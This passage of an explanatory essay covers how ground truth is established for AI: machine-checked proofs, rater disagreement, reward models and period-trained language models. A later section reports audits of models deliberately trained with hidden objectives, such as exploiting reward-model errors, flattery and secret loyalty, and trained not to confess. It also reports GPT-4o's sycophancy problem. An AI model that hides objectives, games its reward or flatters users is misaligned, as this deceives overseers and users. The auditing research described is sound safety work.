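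| List the axioms behind the theorem | A "sorry" or an invented assumption | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Run every file through the kernel again | A result that bypassed the kernel the first time | All accepted |
| Run checkers by other programmers | A bug in the official kernel | Accepted |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A proof of something else | Exact match |

Dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Because that file contains only data, no malicious code hidden in the original could interfere with the checkers. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

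Claude helped with the checking as well as the proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude had written con-leche under Breitner's supervision. This matters less than it would if the verdict were an AI judge's opinion, because a checker gives the same result whoever runs it, the instructions are public, and Claude did not write the official kernel or nanoda.

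On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, and all accepted it.

### The axioms and the kernel

Every formal proof starts from axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. The first of Lean's three standard axioms makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that is not empty, even without a rule for picking it. Under the third, if a definition puts two objects in the same group, the groups they stand for are equal. Few mathematicians object to any of these. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a version of Lean's underlying logic into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. If that set theory contained a contradiction,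 the translation would give no assurance that the logic is consistent, but much of the rest of mathematics would be in doubt too.

The kernel is a more practical concern, because it had failed only four months earlier. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The official kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the kernel could have been made to accept a proof of any statement. The developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

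The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught every one. This is good evidence for using a second checker, although researchers had gone looking for these bugs and nobody had believed a false theorem because of them.

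A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design. It therefore added no protection here, just as a language model adds none when it shares the other models' mistakes. Even checkers with different faults offer limited protection against a proof built to exploit two of them at once, as the Collatz proof was.

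Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first checker written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it cannot accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the software that compiles and runs it, so the developers also translated it into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past all these checkers, which is very unlikely.

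### When the formula means something else

No checker can verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another in Lean always gives a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0.

Now suppose someone wants to know whether there are positive whole numbers x and y with

x² − 2y² = 0.

The equation x² − 2y² = 0 has no solution in positive whole numbers. A solution would make x/y equal to the square root of 2, and mathematicians have known since antiquity that no fraction does. But if a Lean statement declares x and y as natural numbers, x = 1 and y = 1 is a solution, because subtraction on natural numbers in Lean gives 0 when the ordinary result would be negative. The kernel would rightly accept a proof that a solution exists, and a model in training would be rewarded for it, even though the claim is false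 in ordinary arithmetic. Writing the equation as x² = 2y² removes the problem, as does declaring x and y as integers, which include negative numbers.

Xena gives an example in which the mistake makes a true theorem false. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If the statement allows all natural numbers, including 0, then a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is easier to catch, because nobody will be able to prove the false statement. The mistake about the square root of 2 is more dangerous because it makes an impossible task easy.

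In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The natural numbers here must include 0, because n = 0 excludes the zero at −2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean functions must return a value for every input, so the statement excludes that point.

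People unconnected with the proof had written this statement before the proof existed, and experts in number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it. Alpöge's release also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but it supplied its own statements for that case. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests those statements by removing one clause at a time to see which zeros would then be included. Two of the statements need a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros whose real part is 0.

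Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the most intricate ones. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because most mistakes in a definition would make such a precise list false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

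### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 mathematical problems. Less than a day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean's kernel catches sign errors in proofs, but these three manuscripts were not among the roughly 45% that came with some Lean code. The three withdrawals do not give an error rate for the others without code, because nobody had checked them all in a day.

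Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily assume that it did.

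The written argument can also differ from the checked one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step. The theorem is still proved, but the paper's argument for it remains unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues also show that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case, though a person can still check a particular translation.

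### Proofs as a proxy for understanding

The Lean proof settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but many mathematicians want more from a proof. Two months before the Lean proof was released, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. It called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If a machine can produce the solution directly, it may no longer be a reliable sign, and the medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false results could crowd out the ideas.

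Solved problems could then be as misleading a proxy for understanding as cost was for illness. But a checked proof is still excellent evidence that the theorem is true. Mathematicians routinely build on theorems they don't fully understand, and Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that they can build on machine-checked ones too. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work only if the hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. The new proof provides that guarantee, and people can rely on it without understanding the proof.

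This reply does not address the medallists' main concern, since they did not deny that the machines' theorems were true. Alpöge promised to work towards understanding the argument and writing it up properly. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. In the other response published in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of papers. On that view, mathematicians adopted the proxy well before AI companies did.

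*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", similar to the credit traditionally given for new proofs. Lean could check the mathematics in such an explanation, but not whether a reader would find it illuminating. To train a model to write good explanations, developers would need another source of labels, most obviously people's opinions.

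## Ratings by people: emotion labels and chatbot preferences

Many labels record people's opinions because no instrument or proof checker can determine the label. Developers ask people which emotion a comment expresses or which of two chatbot answers is better, and use the replies as ground truth. When raters disagree, developers have to decide whether someone made a mistake or the question has more than one reasonable answer.

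### Five readings of one comment

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments, labelled with 27 emotions and "neutral". The 82 raters were all native English speakers from India. They saw each comment without its author or the discussion around it, and marked every emotion they thought the writer was expressing. Three people rated each comment, and two more rated it if no two of the first three had chosen the same label.

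Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* lists the labels five raters gave to one of the comments, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One rater chose excitement and joy, the second approval and relief, the third admiration, the fourth gratitude, and the fifth approval and desire.

For training, Demszky and colleagues kept every label that at least two raters had chosen. The comment's training label is therefore "approval", though three of the five raters did not choose it. A strict majority rule would have left the comment with no label. Adding raters also makes a chance match more likely, since there are ten possible pairs among five raters, compared with three among three raters.

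The team then trained a language model on these consensus labels. Its average F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number where 1 is perfect, was 0.46. The model scored 0.86 on gratitude, which writers often signal with "thanks", and 0 on grief. Kucharski calculated that it still matched the consensus better than 87% of the human raters did. Because the model had learned to predict the result of the researchers' rule for combining answers, while each rater had reported an opinion, this doesn't make it better than them at reading emotions.

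### Asking the writers

One independent check on emotion labels is to ask the writer what the comment was meant to express. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to submit their own posts and label them with the GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

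Raters who resembled the author reached an average F1 of 0.32 against the author's own labels, and other raters averaged 0.28. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 reached a higher 0.40, but they too missed much of what the authors reported. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found similar mismatches in experiments with customer service chats, including customers who reported annoyance where outside readers saw a neutral message.

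The writers' labels for their own posts also have weaknesses. Some posts were up to a year old, and people may misremember what they felt. But the result suggests that labels like those in GoEmotions are better evidence of what readers see in a comment than of what its writer felt. Readers' reactions are the right target for some purposes, such as when a moderator wants to know whether a comment will upset people.

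### What a vote throws away

Even when readers' reactions are the target, a single label hides how the readers divided. In the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 people judged whether the second sentence in each of 3,113 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A typical split might be 62, 25 and 13, according to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026). A majority vote records only the most common answer, so this pair gets the same label as one on which all 100 people chose that answer.

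Kohli trained some models on the majority label and others on the full split of people's answers. Both kinds picked the most popular answer about equally often, in 77% and 78% of cases, but the uncertainty of models trained on the split matched people's disagreement more closely, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.49 for the others. Kohli also tried a free substitute for the split, blending the same amount of doubt into every label. This gave correlations between 0.45 and 0.49, because a model can't learn which cases people dispute if every case looks equally doubtful.

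The usual test of a model's confidence would not have shown this improvement, because it treats the majority's answer as certainly right. If 62 of 100 people choose an answer and the model gives it a probability of 62%, the test counts the model as underconfident.

Preserving the split costs money because it takes more raters. In Kohli's experiments, about 10 raters per item captured most of the benefit for predicting the proportions, but learning which items people dispute took 20 to 50. Most datasets have three to five raters per item.

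### Estimating each rater's reliability

A simple vote also gives careless and careful raters equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a method for medical records that estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. Researchers now use it widely to combine labels.

The method describes each rater by how often they give each label to items in each true category. The table adapts an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* to three people judging whether a comment is rude. Suppose 20% of comments are rude.

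| Rater | Says "rude" when the comment is rude | Says "rude" when it is not | Answer for this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Rude |
| B | 65% | 30% | Rude |
| C | 90% | 20% | Not rude |

The majority says "rude". To find the probability that the comment really is rude, multiply the share of rude comments by the chance of these three answers to a rude comment:

0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975.

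The same calculation for a comment that is not rude gives

0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

The first number is 11% of their sum, so the comment is probably not rude. Rater C is the most reliable and would seldom miss a rude comment. Rude comments are also rare, which lowers the probability that this one is rude. If half of all comments were rude, that probability would be 34%.

In practice nobody knows the percentages in the table beforehand, so the method estimates them along with the answers:

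1. Start with provisional answers, such as the share of votes for each label.
2. Treat these as correct, and calculate each rater's error rates and how common each kind of item is.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probable answer for every item, as above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A rater who answers at random has almost no influence. One who is consistently wrong can be useful, because the method learns to reverse that person's answers. But multiplying the percentages assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so the method can't correct a faulty convention that most of them share, and it gives less weight to anyone who departs from that convention.

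### The assumption of one true label

The method also assumes that every item has a true label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, states this assumption formally: each item has a single hidden label, and all disagreement is noise around it.

Suppose 100 people judge a remark, and 60 call it rude. If each person is right 60% of the time and half of all remarks are rude, the odds that this one is rude are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The method would report a probability of 99.97%. That is correct if the remark has a true label and raters sometimes get it wrong. But if 60% of people find such remarks rude and 40% don't, the reported probability leaves out the main fact about the remark, which is that people disagree about it.

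Kohli found the same effect in two datasets where more than a hundred people had judged whether content was safe. The Dawid–Skene method assigned labels with more than 99% confidence to 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It attributed the many votes that contradicted its labels to rater error, estimating that raters recognised safe content only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli compared the method's labels with the original split of votes, and acknowledges that this comparison puts any method designed to find a single true label at a disadvantage. Someone who believes that content is either safe or unsafe could accept the confident labels.

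### Disagreement as information

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers should stop treating differences between raters as a defect. She calls them "human label variation" when more than one answer is plausible, and keeps the word "error" for things like lapses of attention. She cites a study of sentence pairs like those in ChaosNLI that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. In practice, she mainly asks dataset makers to publish every rater's answers, as Demszky and colleagues did.

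Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish between a weak and a strong version of this view. Under the weak version, researchers collect many opinions but still reduce them to one label. Under the strong version, they keep all the opinions through training and testing. Basile and colleagues extend the argument to medicine, where specialists grading slides of ovarian cancer have reached an agreement of only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

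The medical example supports keeping the individual answers, but it doesn't show that several of them are right. A patient's cancer has a definite course that later evidence could reveal, unlike the rudeness of a remark.

### Carelessness and missing opinions

Some disagreement comes from people who weren't paying attention, and a dataset that keeps every answer includes theirs. One way to detect this is to ask the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated items in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. One rater had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's friendly greeting, three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

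Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by probable cause. In 25 cases, they judged that the rater had no real opinion, as with the greeting. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, and so could base the next score on a different consideration. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Only four cases looked like confusion or careless reading. The sorting relied on the researchers' judgement and covers only people who had contradicted themselves.

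They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful a request is. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same rater's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equally dangerous request that used different technical wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain all of these contradictions, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and the subject. Removing inconsistent raters would also push harm scores up. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of that gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost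 everything near 100 has little room to vary, but a developer who filters out inconsistent raters as "noise" still makes the standard of harm stricter.

Asking raters the same question twice can miss differences in how they interpret it. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may give the same answers both times, even though they are judging different things.

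### From choices to a reward model

Chatbot developers rely on people's judgements to train a reward model. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one, which is usually easier than giving each answer a score. The reward model learns from these choices to score answers.

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

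P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the average of −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the answer the rater chose. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

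The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. A high score therefore means that the raters would probably choose an answer over the alternatives, not that the answer is good in any absolute sense.

Like the Dawid–Skene method, the formula assumes that one hidden quantity underlies everyone's answers. Suppose 60% of raters usually want a direct answer and 40% usually want one with caveats.

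| Raters | Chance of preferring the direct answer | Lead of the direct answer in points |
|---|---|---|
| First group (60%) | 90% | 2.20 |
| Second group (40%) | 10% | −2.20 |
| Both together | 58% | 0.32 |

The pooled score shows a slight preference for directness, although every rater in the example strongly prefers one style or the other. A chatbot trained to maximise this score will tend to give direct answers to everyone, including the 40% who dislike them. If the groups' sizes were swapped, the lead would become −0.32 and the chatbot would learn to add caveats.

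Real datasets contain such conflicts. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared seven preference datasets and found that the same feature could help an answer in one and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots, but hurt in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. LMArena's voters strongly disliked refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred the chatbot to deflect unethical requests. Developers often mix such datasets, so the resulting scores depend on how much of each they use.

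### Who the raters were

What a chatbot learns can depend on who rates its answers, and early on there were few raters. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. They wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They followed OpenAI's instructions, so their choices partly reflected the company's idea of a good answer.

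### Written principles, AI judges and synthetic labels

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, developers have since handed much of the work to models. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers according to written principles, and developers train a reward model on its judgments about harm. Anyone can read and criticise the principles, which is hard to do with the unstated preferences of 40 raters. But the model still has to interpret words such as "harmful", which it learned to do from human text and earlier human ratings.

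AI judges now also grade finished models in place of human evaluators. They can be better than people at some tasks, as Li and colleagues found when they checked emotion labels against the writers' own reports. Often there is no such independent check, and a judge may give higher grades to answers that resemble its own. A present-day judge also applies present-day standards, which matters when it grades a model trained only on text from before 1930.

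Using several judges helps if they don't share the same errors, and researchers have returned to a 1979 method, Dawid–Skene, to combine their ratings. *AGORA* (2026) proposes a way to combine judges of unequal reliability and compares it with Dawid–Skene, which sorts answers into a fixed number of quality classes. *AGORA* shows that if quality varies continuously, using fixed classes leaves an error that more data does not remove. Both methods assume that each answer has one true quality for the judges to estimate.

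Some training examples are now artificial as well. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, describes researchers who generated images of rare brain tumours to train a model to detect real ones. Such data don't record anything that happened, so developers judge them by how well the trained model performs. This can work for tumours because the finished model can be tested on real patients. When a model both generates answers and rates their quality, a test by another model may only confirm that the two favour similar answers. Offenhuber adds that machine-made labels are often too numerous for anyone to check closely, and that people may trust them mainly because a large technology company produced them.

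### What raters' habits teach a model

A reward model learns whatever helps predict raters' choices, including habits nobody intended to reward. The best-known result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company believed the new reward had weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy.

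Movva and colleagues found related preferences in the data that developers use for training. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, raters were 12 percentage points more likely to choose an answer if it was optimistic and left out criticism. On Reddit, people instead preferred critical answers that stressed bad consequences. The preference for agreeable answers therefore depends on the raters and the setting, and developers could partly avoid it by choosing other data.

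Raters for HH-RLHF disliked uncertainty. An answer that expressed doubt or deflected the question was 14 points less likely to win, and one that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question was 7 points more likely to win. These choices may have been sensible, since people want help with their problems. But a model trained on them can learn to sound more certain than is justified, and earlier research cited by Movva and colleagues found that training on this dataset increases overconfidence.

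Preference data can also mislead about what raters think. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that raters were rejecting green advice in answers to unrelated questions, not expressing hostility to the environment, and 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these ratings could mark down environmental advice even when a user asks for it.

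Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) found that the raters who contradicted themselves most also gave lower harm scores. Treating all raters equally therefore makes the average more permissive, which a model could learn unintentionally. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

### Finding habits with sparse autoencoders

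Researchers can test for a habit they already suspect, such as a preference for long answers. To find habits that nobody has thought of, Movva and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to the preference data. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a combination of a few features. Researchers developed it mainly for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

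The method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to represent how the two differ. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. That limit pushes each feature towards a recognisable meaning, such as "uses emojis". GPT-5 then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. A smaller model applies the description to other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the model's judgements don't match the feature's values.

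Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the raters' choices with the formula

P(A over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, z is the strength of the feature, and ℓ is the difference in length between the answers. The number β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length, and α and γ are fitted along with it.

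The features captured about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. In a sample of 5,000 choices that raters had explained in writing, an AI judge also found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Developers can also use the method to find out what a dataset can't measure before they pay anyone for ratings. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, for example, raters can never show a preference for a religious one. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to talk to the chatbot about values, but the answers in PRISM differed mostly in tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment, which had asked one model for four answers with diverse values, got answers that differed more in substance.

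On LMArena, the strongest pattern was that raters disliked refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many of these pairs, one chatbot had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had complied. Movva and colleagues switched which answer was marked as preferred in the 1,000 pairs where the pattern was strongest, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no loss in its other abilities.

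This is a large effect for a small correction, but people had to decide that the pattern was a fault, as they did with LIME's lists of words. Visitors to LMArena may have wanted the answers they voted for, so the new labels record what the researchers think the visitors should have chosen. The method's short descriptions are also incomplete, and it finds features that correlate with people's choices without showing that the features caused those choices. A reward model can learn such a feature whether or not it did.

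Other researchers look inside the models. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a small preference model from features that a sparse autoencoder finds in an existing language model. In a test on truthfulness, four of the ten most important features concerned whether a statement is correct, including one for "untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) makes the autoencoder part of the reward model, so researchers can see which features go with high scores. One of these features responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

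### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

A list of the raters' preferences doesn't show what a chatbot has learned from them. If a reward model scores answers with bullet points too highly, a chatbot may learn only to use bullet points. It could also learn more generally to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the user would be better off without it. A chatbot that learned the first might behave like one that learned the second in ordinary conversations.

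In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a problem of the second kind. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) summarises how they used an exploitable reward model to train a chatbot with a hidden objective, then compared auditing techniques by how well each helped to diagnose it. Teams of investigators searched for the chatbot's tendency to exploit the reward model's errors. Because the researchers had trained the chatbot to have this tendency, they knew the right answer and could tell whether an investigation had succeeded, which is impossible with a model whose aims nobody knows.

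Some techniques from that experiment use unusual prompts. One prompts the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because the model may have learned to conceal something only when writing as the assistant. Another removes the chat format and has the model continue plain text.

A technique that works on one model may not work on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, excessive deference to users and secret loyalty to a country. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents that described the behaviour, a method inspired by the 2025 experiment. They also trained all the models not to confess.

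The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target, used whatever extra tool the researchers had provided, and then made ten guesses. An AI judge decided whether any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automatically generated prompts for plain-text continuation | 58.0% |
| Automatically generated prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
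| Automatically generated openings that the target must continue | 51.6% |
| Changing the target's internal activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the target's internals. They used many varied prompts written by a second model, and without those prompts the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of target. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up useful evidence and still not help, because the agent neglected it, couldn't separate it from noise or failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

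Models that had learned from documents were also easier to audit than those that had learned from examples, so techniques that work on the first kind may look more powerful than they are. All 56 behaviours were artificial, like the nodules that researchers insert into lung scans, and may not resemble a habit that a chatbot picks up from thousands of ordinary ratings.

*Spilling the Beans* instead trains a model to report its own objectives, which requires no access to its activations. The reports would be most useful for objectives that nobody had planted, but an auditor has no known answer to check those reports against.

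## Language models trained only on old text

Old books and newspapers allow an experiment similar to the audits of planted behaviours, but with beliefs that people really held. A language model trained only on text from before 1913 learns what writers of the time took for granted, and readers today already know much of what those writers got wrong. In training, the correct prediction is always the word the writer put next. If nearly every physicist in the training text writes that light travels through an invisible ether, the model lowers its loss by predicting text that says the same.

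A modern model told to answer as if it were 1910 is a poor substitute for one trained only on old text, because its training text also covered what happened next. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much hindsight can help. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival accounts had reinterpreted the evidence, for example Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether theory. It was right in 87% of trials when it saw the real names and in 48% when the researchers disguised them, compared with 50% for guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model recognised every time because its formula looks the same whatever the symbols are called.

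### The models

Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each and training text cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. In *History LLMs*, its makers, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, present such models as a way of giving the past a voice. SourceForge's copy of the project's page, also titled *History LLMs*, calls them "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their era.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. Its developers chose that date because American copyright on works from 1930 had just expired. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Its training text stops at 1913, the last year before the First World War, and contains 54 billion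 tokens, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard Library's collections. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters, and its training text stops at 1900.

Old text is scarce, and software has to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, training on ordinary scanned text achieved only 30% as much as training on text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software based on language models makes fewer errors, but the researchers could not use it because it sometimes inserted modern facts into old pages.

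### Testing the cutoff

Developers check a cutoff by measuring how improbable a model finds descriptions of later events. The usual measure of this surprise is

bits per byte = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) / (B × ln 2).

p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities the model gave to the description's successive tokens, and B is the description's length in bytes, with one byte per ordinary letter. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, and dividing by B allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Each extra bit means the model gave the text half the probability.

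Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how improbable each model rated them. They also tested recall of 1,744 of the events by asking the models what each was and when it happened. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers. Under the looser grading standard, an answer counted if it added a correct detail that was not in the question.

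| Model (tuned to answer questions, where such a version exists) | Text up to | Surprise before cutoff | Surprise after cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.54 | 2.19 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
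| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

For talkie, a 100-byte description of an earlier event has an average surprisal of 132 bits, compared with 187 bits for a later event. Each extra bit halves the probability that talkie assigns to the description, so the 55-bit difference halves it 55 times. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, surprisal is about the same for events from all these centuries. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test with nearly 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*. Surprisal for talkie's base model was higher for events after 1930, rising most for those in the 1950s and 1960s and then levelling off.

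A model that recalls few events overall will also show few leaks, so the low figures in the table's last column don't rule out leaked text. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it also recalled almost no earlier ones. TypewriterLM recalled a smaller share of later events than talkie, but also far fewer earlier events. If leaked text were as easy to recall as the rest, talkie's training text would cover about 1.7% of the later events (its 0.9% recall of later events divided by its 53.3% recall of earlier ones), and TypewriterLM's would cover about 3%. These estimates are rough because they are based on about nine answers from talkie and seven from TypewriterLM, some of which may have been lucky guesses.

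By the stricter standard, which also required the right year, talkie recalled 34.5% of earlier events, up from 2.9% before its developers tuned it for conversation. Most of the increase probably comes from learning to answer questions at all, since an untuned model only continues text.

### What surprise measures

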